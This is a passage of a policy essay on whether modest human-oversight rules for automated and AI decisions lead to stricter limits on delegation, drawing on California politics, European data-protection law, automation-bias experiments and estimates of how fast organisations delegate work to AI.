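Some insurers have reason to oppose a human-oversight requirement, and others have reason to support one. Health insurers wanted to use AI to decide claims and fought the provision in SB 1120 that gives a clinician the final say. Liability insurers gain if human review prevents expensive mistakes, and they can require it as a condition of cover. In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some liability policies. If an employer can't insure an AI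 decision, it may leave the decision to a person even if no law requires it. But an insurer that learns to price the risk will want to sell cover for as many AI decisions as possible, so this pressure could fade as insurers gain experience.

AI developers that already meet a standard can gain from a law that makes their competitors meet it. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, endorsed California's 2025 law requiring large developers to publish their safety practices. DuPont supported controls on CFCs once it had a substitute to sell. But a limit on delegating decisions to AI would shrink the market for any developer's AI, whereas a ban on CFCs enlarged the market for DuPont's substitute. A developer might still accept such a limit for other reasons, including fear of what its systems could do.

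Premise 2 therefore has some support, since these rules probably do create and enrich businesses. Premise 3 has less. The businesses that benefit most from oversight requirements gain when more decisions are delegated under supervision, while the unions and professions that want people to keep making the decisions existed before the requirements. Oversight might strengthen those older groups by giving their members jobs as reviewers, though the truck drivers had this advantage for several years and it didn't save the rule.

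### The money on the other side

Premise 4 holds only if supporters of stronger limits outweigh their opponents. The AI industry has prepared for that contest on a scale that renewable energy companies never faced over California's climate law. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates friendly to AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In early 2026 Meta was preparing to spend a further $65 million on state elections.

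Public First, a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, set out to raise about $50 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026. If both sides spent what they had announced by then, the industry's committees would spend almost four times as much as Public First. In 2010, by contrast, the defenders of California's climate law had three times as much money as their opponents.

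A fight over benefit claims would draw less money than these totals. Donors to Leading the Future worry mainly about rules for developers and having to follow different rules in each state. A limit on what a benefits office may delegate would affect few of them directly. On the other side, Anthropic's money is not set aside for supporting limits on delegation, and Anthropic has a less straightforward commercial interest in stricter policy here than the clean-technology investors who defended California's climate law had.

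Money hasn't decided every contest either. Supporters of the Californian labour bills told Merchant that the Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry had spent millions of dollars opposing them, but the unions won most of what they wanted. They had members, endorsements and a governor who needed both, none of which a political committee can easily buy. The contest over trucks suggests that these advantages help less when a company's whole product is at stake.

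### A federal rule could become a ceiling

The industry can also seek federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, instead of fighting in every state. The House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill, which cut the clean-energy credits, also included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulation. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

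In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal state laws, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, kept signing new ones. Reed Smith counts more than twenty new AI-related laws in California in the autumn of 2026. Just before Newsom signed the last of them, AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that, according to WilmerHale, favours industry self-regulation over government oversight.

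Preemption is a particular danger for a gradual sequence because legislators could accept it in exchange for a modest oversight requirement. Congress could require human review of important AI decisions nationwide and forbid states to demand more. Developers would get one rule instead of fifty, auditors would get a national market, and legislators could say they had acted. California might then be unable to enforce its limits for teachers or nurses. The early policy would be blocking stricter ones, which is the clearest form bad lock-in could take here.

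A national minimum that lets states go further could have the opposite effect, as California's stricter vehicle standards did. Anyone who supports a modest federal oversight rule as a first step should therefore care more about whether states can exceed it than about how many hours of review it requires.

### A worried public with other things to vote on

Surveys have generally found that more Americans are concerned than excited about AI, and that this is true of both Republicans and Democrats. The California Federation of Labor Unions says polls also show strong support for its bills among workers across the political spectrum, though it has an interest in citing favourable results.

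People who share this concern are the kind of large, scattered group that Olson thought would rarely organise. Many of them may also worry about something else, such as losing their jobs, and not mind if software approves their insurance claims. An oversight requirement might even reassure them and so weaken their interest in the stricter rule meant to follow it.

Organised groups can use diffuse public concern without waiting for the public to organise. The labour federation did this when it linked AI to a presidential endorsement, since Newsom could expect the bills to be popular with the public as well as to win him union support. Wilson's scheme would class this as entrepreneurial politics, with the unions in the role that campaigners played in getting the car-safety laws passed. It works best for causes the unions already support, so a claimant who wants an official to decide her case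 depends on the official's union wanting the same thing.

The lack of a clear party divide is a better sign. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote would be hard to imagine on a carbon price, and Republicans helped to sponsor the bill on autonomous delivery vehicles. This bipartisan support may not last. Newsom's announcement of the new laws, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), includes a joke that superintelligence was clearly not coming from the White House. If limits on AI come to look like a Democratic cause, Republican voters who want them may see their representatives vote with the party, as happened to supporters of clean energy in 2025.

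## Whether oversight rules restrain delegation or make it acceptable

Premise 5 is that a modest oversight requirement survives and keeps its force until a government can adopt a stricter one. California's rules are too new to test this. Europe has restricted automated decisions since 1978 and has rewritten the restriction several times, so its record is the longest available.

### A French rule spreads and softens

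In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to a commission of inquiry and then to the data protection law of January 1978. The law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, but it allowed public offices and companies to use such a profile as long as it was not the only basis for a decision.

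The rule for courts is a limit on delegation. The rule for offices and companies works more like an oversight requirement, because they can comply by having a person also consider the case.

The law also created an agency to enforce it, the CNIL. In 1989, the CNIL refused to let Fiat's French branch send staff records to Italy, which still had no data protection law, until the company promised to protect them. In *Building Transnational Civil Liberties*, the political scientist Abraham Newman (2008) argues that national agencies used this power over transfers to push a reluctant European Commission into proposing a common law. This is close to what the theory of sequencing predicts, though the lobbying came from regulators rather than an industry.

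The Commission's first draft, in 1990, followed the French wording closely. Article 15 of the final Data Protection Directive, adopted in 1995, gave people a right not to be subject to some decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covered decisions that significantly affected them and relied on an evaluation of, for instance, their work or creditworthiness. The Commission had warned in 1992 that a computer's results have "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker might give them too much weight. But Article 15 did little to prevent this, because it did not apply if a person had a real part in the decision.

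Article 15 allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. France adopted the exception for contracts when it brought its own law into line in 2004. In 2018 it went further and let public offices make some fully automated decisions, provided they could explain in detail how the algorithm worked. The Constitutional Council accepted the change but ruled that an office couldn't rely solely on an algorithm that rewrites its own rules outside the office's control.

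The French rule had therefore spread across the EU while getting weaker in France. Nearly fifty years later, France still bans courts from judging people by automated profile. Courts are a special case, because judges are a powerful profession and few companies were hoping to sell them automated verdicts. But the ban is another example, like California's rules for teachers and nurses, of a narrow limit that proved easier to keep than a broad requirement.

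### Fines, and a wider idea of what a decision is

People rarely used Article 15. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave pointed out in *Minding the Machine* (2001) that it applied only if a decision met a series of conditions, several of them ambiguous. The EU replaced Article 15 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and began to apply in May 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The consent exception was new and loosened the rule. In return, people subject to a decision under the contract or consent exception can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The biggest change was the penalty, which can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

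The Commission proposed the regulation in 2012, and the European Parliament pressed for a strict version. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 strengthened Parliament's case. National regulators also strengthened it that year by arguing for stricter rules on profiling through an advisory group that the 1995 directive had created. The group later issued guidelines in which it interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition. It wrote that a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement" and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

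The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA wouldn't explain the score in detail and maintained that it only produced numbers, while banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the applicant would otherwise have no effective protection, because the bank usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

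The SCHUFA judgment makes it harder for companies to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because a person made the final decision. It now matters how much that person relied on the score. If a contractor's system recommends refusing benefit claims and officials nearly always agree, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision. How far the judgment applies beyond credit scoring is still uncertain.

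Because the rule already existed, one loan applicant and a German court that referred the case were enough for this step, and no new coalition had to form.

### What drivers did with the rule

Some drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had already sued in Amsterdam under the GDPR over automated dismissal, backed by a British drivers' union. In April 2023 an appeal court found that Uber had deactivated some drivers by automated decision and that the human involvement it described was little more than symbolic.

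Regulators took longer to act. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for breaching Article 22 and its duty to inform drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators. Uber's system had suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The fine was the second largest yet under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human review.

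Although it came four years after the period under investigation, the fine shows that the requirement has some force. The authority's deputy chair said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." But Uber could meet that requirement by hiring reviewers while still letting software choose whom to remove.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of October 2024 is stricter. It covers people who find work through apps such as Uber's. Under it, any decision to suspend or dismiss them, or to do them equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". The Commission's 2021 proposal had offered mainly explanations and a right to review. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

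The path from the GDPR to the EU's Platform Work Directive is the best European example of an oversight rule leading to a limit on delegation. Drivers used the GDPR to get evidence about how apps managed them and to bring test cases, and lawmakers then adopted a stricter rule for platform work. But the directive was mainly about whether platform workers count as employees, an issue unions had campaigned on for years. The GDPR probably made the problem of automated dismissal easier to prove, but it is less clear that the limit would have failed without it.

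### Oversight for systems that only advise

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends oversight to systems that leave the final decision to a person. Developers of "high-risk" systems, which include those used to assess eligibility for public benefits, must design them so that people can interpret the output, disregard it or stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

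An expert group appointed by the European Commission listed human oversight among its requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019, and the Commission included it in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Both drew vocabulary and some experience from the GDPR. But most of the Act's structure comes from product-safety law, and a European AI law would probably have required oversight even without the GDPR's Article 22.

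The Act also has a limit similar to one in the French law of 1978. Since February 2025 it has banned anyone in the EU from using AI to predict, solely by profiling a person, that they will commit a crime. Here too, the word "solely" allows a system that supports a human assessment based on facts.

### Britain and the EU loosen the rules

Britain had to apply Article 22 while it belonged to the EU. In 2021, a year after it left, a government taskforce proposed abolishing the rule. Both main parties then supported relaxing it. A Conservative bill to do so lapsed at the 2024 election, and the new Labour government passed its own version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

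Before the Act, British organisations needed an exception to make a significant decision by software alone. Now they need one only if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. Otherwise they must tell the person about the decision and let them challenge it and get a human to intervene. A disability claim would still come under the stricter rule because it involves health data, but a job application usually wouldn't.

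In the EU, the Commission proposed changes to both the GDPR and the AI Act in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. By early December 2026 the three reforms had got this far:

| Reform | Status | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Passed 19 June 2025; rules on automated decisions in force since 5 February 2026 | Permits most fully automated decisions, with a right to human intervention |
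| EU omnibus on AI | In force since 27 July 2026 | Delays Article 14 of the AI Act |
| EU omnibus on data | National governments agreed a position on 21 October 2026; Parliament still has to adopt its own | Would make the contract exception in Article 22 easier to use |

The AI reform is the simplest. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines* notes that the reform appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

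The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the reform as maintaining the law's main provisions. Article 14 is still there, but no office has yet had to comply with it, so it can't have created many of the reviewers or skills that a later policy might build on. The same reform that postponed this broad requirement also added narrow bans. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent have been illegal since 2 December 2026.

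The data reform is still undecided. The Commission wanted to replace the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. It also wanted to let companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. Regulators currently hold that automation isn't "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work as well.

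AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, and human intervention could become a "formal rather than meaningful safeguard".

National governments agreed with some of this. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a compromise text, keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. But the contract change remained in the draft's recitals, the explanatory passages that courts use to interpret a law. The Council of the EU's May draft (2026) states that a company may automate a decision that a person could also have made. If the final law keeps this wording, an online lender could use software to refuse every unsuitable applicant,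 and applicants would get a human review only if they knew they could ask for one and did so.

The governments agreed their overall position on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February. Parliament has more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the data protection and privacy parts to consider, according to *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb. The two sides can negotiate a final text only once Parliament has settled its position.

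Regulators, privacy groups and organised labour have all defended the existing rule. Sweden's main business federation complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the governments had retreated from simplification. Earlier data laws created some of the rule's defenders, so the GDPR has a constituency of sorts. That constituency has softened the Commission's proposal but hasn't stopped it. It achieved less in Britain, where a single parliament could change the law.

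Enforcement may get stricter at the same time. The EU's data protection regulators have chosen automated decisions in recruitment for their 2027 joint enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### Ratcheting up, or only out

For each step, Pahle and colleagues would ask whether a barrier existed, whether the earlier rule helped overcome it, and whether a stricter rule followed as a result. The entries below are judgements, and those in the last column are the least certain.

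| Step | Direction | How much the earlier rule helped |
|---|---|---|
| France to the 1995 directive | Out, to the whole EU, with more exceptions | A great deal, through the agencies that national laws had created |
| 1995 directive to the GDPR | Mostly up, through fines and new rights | Considerably, though the Snowden disclosures also helped |
| GDPR to SCHUFA | Out, to companies that produce scores | Entirely, since the court was interpreting the rule |
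| GDPR to the AI Act | Out, to systems that only advise | A little |
| GDPR to the Platform Work Directive | Up, to a limit on delegation for one kind of work | Probably a fair amount |

The step from French law to the 1995 directive comes closest to passing the test. Businesses and the Commission had resisted a common law, but agencies created by earlier laws made that resistance harder to sustain, and the directive followed. It was broader than the earlier laws but not stricter. The Platform Work Directive did introduce a stricter rule, but the evidence that the GDPR caused it is weaker.

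Most of Europe's record is therefore ratcheting out. The general rule has never become a general limit on delegation. Over almost half a century, it has gained better penalties and a court that takes it seriously, but also more exceptions. This partly supports premise 5. The requirement survived, but its force depended on enforcement that came late, and Britain weakened it as soon as it could.

### People who can't do what the rule asks

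In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks the survival of such rules may itself be a problem. His survey of 41 such policies led him to two objections.

Green first objects that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is or to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. When they overrule it, they often make the result worse.

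His second objection is that if review doesn't catch errors, requiring it gives a false sense of security, and a rule meant to restrain delegation makes delegation easier to defend. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed system by pointing to the official who checks its output. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame that official instead of the managers who bought the system.

The objection applies to the benefits example. A minister who proposed letting software refuse disability claims on its own would face an outcry. Much of that outcry might fade if the minister said an official would review every refusal, even if the officials upheld nearly all of them.

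Some evidence suggests that adding people to AI decision-making reassures the public. *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an online experiment in which 572 people judged different ways of making EU decisions. Respondents tended to see AI deciding alone as illegitimate, but they rated politicians working with AI about as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results. The arrangement was hypothetical, and respondents had no way to know whether the politicians would really scrutinise the AI's advice. Most people whom an oversight rule is meant to reassure can't know this either.

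### How often reviewers defer

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms to a standard category of cancer risk. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
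|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These were trained professionals doing their ordinary task. Expertise helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, so it did not make review a dependable safeguard.

Reviewers also tend to miss unfairness. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that participants needed guidance on when to overrule the AI.

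Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *No Thoughts Just AI*, in which 528 people chose job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, participants picked white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When given severely biased recommendations, they followed the bias up to 90 percent of the time. Preparation can help a little, since taking a test about unconscious associations beforehand reduced the bias by about 13 percent.

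Not every experiment finds that people are especially deferential to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three studies in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. People were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second study, they were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whatever its source. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because their study took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

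This weakens the claim that people defer more to software than to other people, but it gives little reason to think oversight rules work. A reviewer who defers to an algorithm as much as to a colleague will still approve many of its mistakes.

Most of these experiments tested people who were not responsible for the outcome and had little information beyond the AI's advice. Officials who know their cases may do better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes an unplanned test in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault produced wrong risk scores for some families reported to a child-abuse hotline. Staff, who could consult other records, were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

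Improvements in AI make the problem harder to judge. If a system makes one mistake in a thousand decisions, deferring to it is usually right, and reviewers who overrule it may do more harm than good. But a reviewer who has just approved 999 correct decisions is less likely to notice the mistake.

### Review that could work, and records that could show it doesn't

Defenders of oversight can reply that most of the failures come from weak rules. An official with ten seconds, no training and a manager who discourages disagreement will defer to the system. The GDPR guidelines and the AI Act already call for overseers with competence and authority. Neither sets a minimum time per case, which would be the most expensive condition to meet and probably the most important.

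Choosing reviewers well could also help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on bail. When they overruled it, 90 percent did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. A court would have good reason to let the better judges overrule the algorithm, but it could identify them only by recording judges' decisions and the outcomes.

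Such records are the strongest reply to Green from the standpoint of sequencing, because a requirement that fails visibly could build the case for a stricter one. The simplest record is how often officials overrule the system, but it's easy to misread. Let *e* be the share of the system's refusals that are wrong, *q* the share of wrong refusals that officials catch, and *f* the share of correct refusals that they overturn by mistake. The override rate is then

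R = eq + (1 − e)f

Suppose that two offices each overturn 5 refusals in 1,000 and never overturn a correct one.

| | Wrong refusals | Caught by officials | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Office B | 5 | 5 | 0 |

An office with a poor system and inattentive officials can have the same override rate as one with an excellent system and careful officials, so an agency could present the rate in either office as proof that its system works.

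To tell them apart, the agency has to measure *q*. It could slip in files it knows are wrong and count how many the officials catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but it doesn't generally require agencies to test their reviewers like this or to publish the results.

Even a crude record of how often staff overrule an algorithm can give critics more concrete evidence than a general worry about algorithms. From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, used the figure to argue that human control was largely nominal. The override rate didn't decide the case when the country's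 Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018. The tribunal objected that the rules on personal data belonged in a statute and not in a ministerial regulation. The government abandoned the scheme in 2019.

Evidence that officials catch few errors could lead a minister to limit delegation, but the minister could just as well conclude that the officials are a waste of money and let the system decide alone. The choice will depend partly on how many errors the system makes and on who is organised to use the evidence. People refused benefits usually lack a union like the one Uber's drivers had, though their advisers and some officials' unions might act for them.

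Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that any human oversight it proposes works, and then get public approval. These requirements are stricter than the European rules and would probably be harder to enact than those were. But they would stop agencies from justifying a system by pointing to human oversight that hasn't been tested.

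### Improvement, for the most part

By Bernstein and Hoffmann's standard, the European rules have mainly brought improvement. People can find out more about automated decisions than they could in 1978, and some drivers and loan applicants have won their cases. But companies and public offices delegate far more decisions than they did then, and the law mostly regulates how they do it.

Britain's reform is closer to reinforcing delegation than restraining it. The right to ask for human intervention is now part of what makes a fully automated decision lawful, much as Green feared. The reform may still help individuals who use that right, but it gives employers and lenders a clear legal route to automate decisions that they could previously automate only under an exception.

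The Platform Work Directive reserves dismissals for people, so it could start a transformation in one small area. Whether it does depends on what national authorities accept as a human decision. The directive sets no minimum time for making one, and if an app company's staff approved each dismissal in ten seconds, the company would have recreated the symbolic review that the Amsterdam court rejected.

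## Whether there is time for a gradual sequence

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which requires that a person make any decision to dismiss a worker, came six years after the GDPR began to apply. That is quick for a policy sequence but may be slow for AI. Premise 6 is that strong limits on delegation arrive before delegation is too entrenched to limit.

| Sequence | First policy | Later policy | Years |
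|---|---|---|---|
| German renewable energy | Feed-in act, 1991 | Energy package, 2011 | 20 |
| Californian climate policy | Vehicle emissions law, 2002 | Emissions targets, 2016 | 14 |
| European rules on automated dismissal | GDPR, 2018 | Platform Work Directive, 2024 | 6 |
| Ozone treaty | Agreement to halve CFC use, 1987 | Faster phase-out for rich countries, 1992 | 5 |
| Human teachers in Californian public colleges | Community colleges, 2024 | State university, 2026 | 2 |

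Germany and California needed time for solar power to get cheaper and for the companies selling it to grow. Both governments tightened their policies several times, so they didn't wait the full 20 or 14 years for results. California took only two years to extend its limit from community colleges to the state university, but it was copying an existing rule and had no large industry to fight.

### How fast delegation could spread

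Delegation at the AI company Anthropic has moved much faster. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

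New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. If *s* is the share of work that an organisation has delegated and *t* is the number of months since that share was 1 percent, the curve is

s/(1 − s) = (0.01/0.99) × e^(rt)

Anthropic's two figures give a rate *r* of about 0.71 a month. The table applies the same curve to organisations that move more slowly.

| Speed compared with Anthropic | From 1 to 26 percent | From 1 to 90 percent |
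|---|---|---|
| Same | 5 months | 10 months |
| One-fifth | 2 years | 4 years |
| One-tenth | 4 years | 8 years |
| One-twentieth | 8 years | 16 years |

Even if an office delegated decisions at a tenth of Anthropic's speed, it would finish well before a sequence as long as California's could produce a strict rule. But two data points are too few to establish a curve, and real adoption may stall at any level.

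Anthropic is also a poor guide to the rest of society. Its staff build the technology, much of their work is software that a computer can test in minutes, and few laws require that a person do any of it. Leading a piece of work also doesn't necessarily mean deciding what happens. When Anthropic published the 26 percent estimate, it said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 coding sessions by Claude's users, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Anthropic produced the 26 percent estimate itself, and it benefits if customers and investors think Claude is very capable.

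Figures from finance, medicine and government suggest that AI use there is widespread but more limited, though the figures are about two years old. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75 percent of British financial firms were using AI, but firms described only 2 percent of their uses as fully autonomous decision-making. The American Medical Association found that the share of doctors using AI rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024, and that paperwork was the most common use. Eleven American federal agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office.

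Individuals may delegate more readily than institutions. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, in more than half of which people delegated consequential tasks. These people chose to use Claude, so the study can't show how much a benefits office would delegate. A tenth of Anthropic's speed is only a guess for such an office, though a reasonable one.

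### Why an office can't easily take decisions back

Delegation can become hard to reverse long before an office delegates 90 percent of its decisions, because reversing it requires the office to still have people who can make them. The office with 100,000 benefit claims a year needs about 31 officials if they decide every claim at 30 minutes each, but only one if AI decides the claims and officials review 5 percent.

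Suppose a later government wants officials to decide every claim again, and each experienced official can train two recruits a year. An office that kept 16 officials could rebuild its staff within a year. An office that kept one would have 3 officials after a year, 9 after two and 27 after three, so rebuilding would take almost four years. A minister facing a wait that long would probably leave the AI system in place.

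The officials who stay may also lose their skills. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, some worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. The effect depends on which tasks AI takes over. Anthropic's Economic Index of January 2026 estimates that travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine work such as buying tickets, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. An official whose AI system weighs the medical evidence while she sends out the letters has, like the travel agent, lost the complex work and kept the routine work.

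Organisations also build their other systems around AI. Nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, and companies were embedding it in their workflows. Such a workflow may have no point at which a person could decide anything, and it may produce far more decisions than people could make. If the benefits office rechecks every claimant monthly, returning to human decisions would take 375 officials instead of 31, unless the office gave up the rechecks. Anthropic has gone much further, with about 30,000 AI agents working simultaneously on its main internal platform in August. KSL reports that every action was first checked, either automatically or by a person, and that there were more than a billion such decisions that month. If people made all those checks at ten seconds each, Anthropic would need about 21,000 people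 to do it.

Competition makes delegation hard for companies to reverse, though a benefits office, which has no rivals, doesn't face this problem. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea but promised nothing similar, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Four subscribers to AI services then sued the companies, alleging that a coordinated slowdown would violate antitrust law. An insurer that wanted to bring back human decisions could lose business if it acted alone and risk a lawsuit if it agreed with competitors to act together, but a law binding all insurers would solve both problems.

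### Starting modest

The main argument for a modest first rule is that a government can pass it (premise 1). California and the EU have passed such rules, although Newsom vetoed the first version of the No Robo Bosses Act and the EU has postponed Article 14 of the AI Act. Congress has not, and its Republican leaders wanted to override state AI laws.

The elections of November 2026 upended that plan (Rijo, 2026, *Democrats win Congress*). From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Neither majority is large enough to override a veto by President Trump, who promised in September not to "hinder or stifle" the industry. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, so the next modest rules will probably come from states. Premise 1 therefore holds for some governments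 but is still doubtful for the US federal government.

The greatest risk of this strategy is that the strict rule comes too late. Europe took six years to get from the GDPR to the Platform Work Directive. That would be fast enough for an office moving at a tenth of Anthropic's speed, which would have delegated about two-thirds of its decisions by then. But an office moving at a fifth of Anthropic's speed would have passed 90 percent after four years.

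A modest rule can also block a stricter one. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have required registered outside evaluators to assess the most advanced models. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including California's 2025 law on developers' safety practices. Critics called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on advanced AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Anthropic then agreed to change the wording on state laws and reconsider the draft's risk thresholds.

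### Starting strict

A government could instead keep a class of decisions with people and relax the limit as evidence accumulates. This makes sense because delegating too early can take longer to correct than delegating too late. In the earlier example, having officials decide claims cost €13 more per claim than having them review AI decisions, or €1.3 million a year for 100,000 claims. If three years of evidence showed that the AI system was reliable, the office would have spent €3.9 million unnecessarily, but it could relax the limit at once. If it had delegated first and the system proved unreliable, it might need four years to rebuild its staff.

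California kept driverless heavy trucks off its public roads while companies developed the technology, then relaxed the ban in April 2026. The Teamsters' lawsuit shows that relaxing a strict rule can also provoke opposition, because the people the rule protected have something to lose.

The more common worry is that a strict proposal provokes a backlash before it becomes law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that the attempt left AI safety policy worse off. The bill's critics largely kept opposing it even after its supporters made substantial concessions, and he expected them to be more effective next time because they now knew one another and which arguments to use.

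Leicht adds that rules against future dangers impose burdens immediately, while their benefits may not be visible for years. Warnings about dangers that are slow to appear can also make officials less willing to believe later, better-founded ones. He would have used the early years to build government institutes that test AI models. Such institutes attract less opposition and can make credible recommendations when a danger becomes concrete.

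Later events partly support this. The industry did organise, and by 2026 it was spending heavily on elections. But it had strong reasons to do so even without SB 1047, since its profits were growing and many states were writing AI laws. California passed a narrower law on the same subject only a year after the veto, with Anthropic's support, and the failed bill may have made that law look like a reasonable compromise. SB 1047 seems unlikely to have done lasting damage in California, though it may have helped the industry recruit allies elsewhere.

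The institutes have also had mixed success. The American one has survived under a new name, and in October 2026 it and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. Leicht concedes that his argument is weaker if AI's risks grow in sudden jumps, because advocates who waited might then get no warning to justify the wait.

### Preparing for a shock

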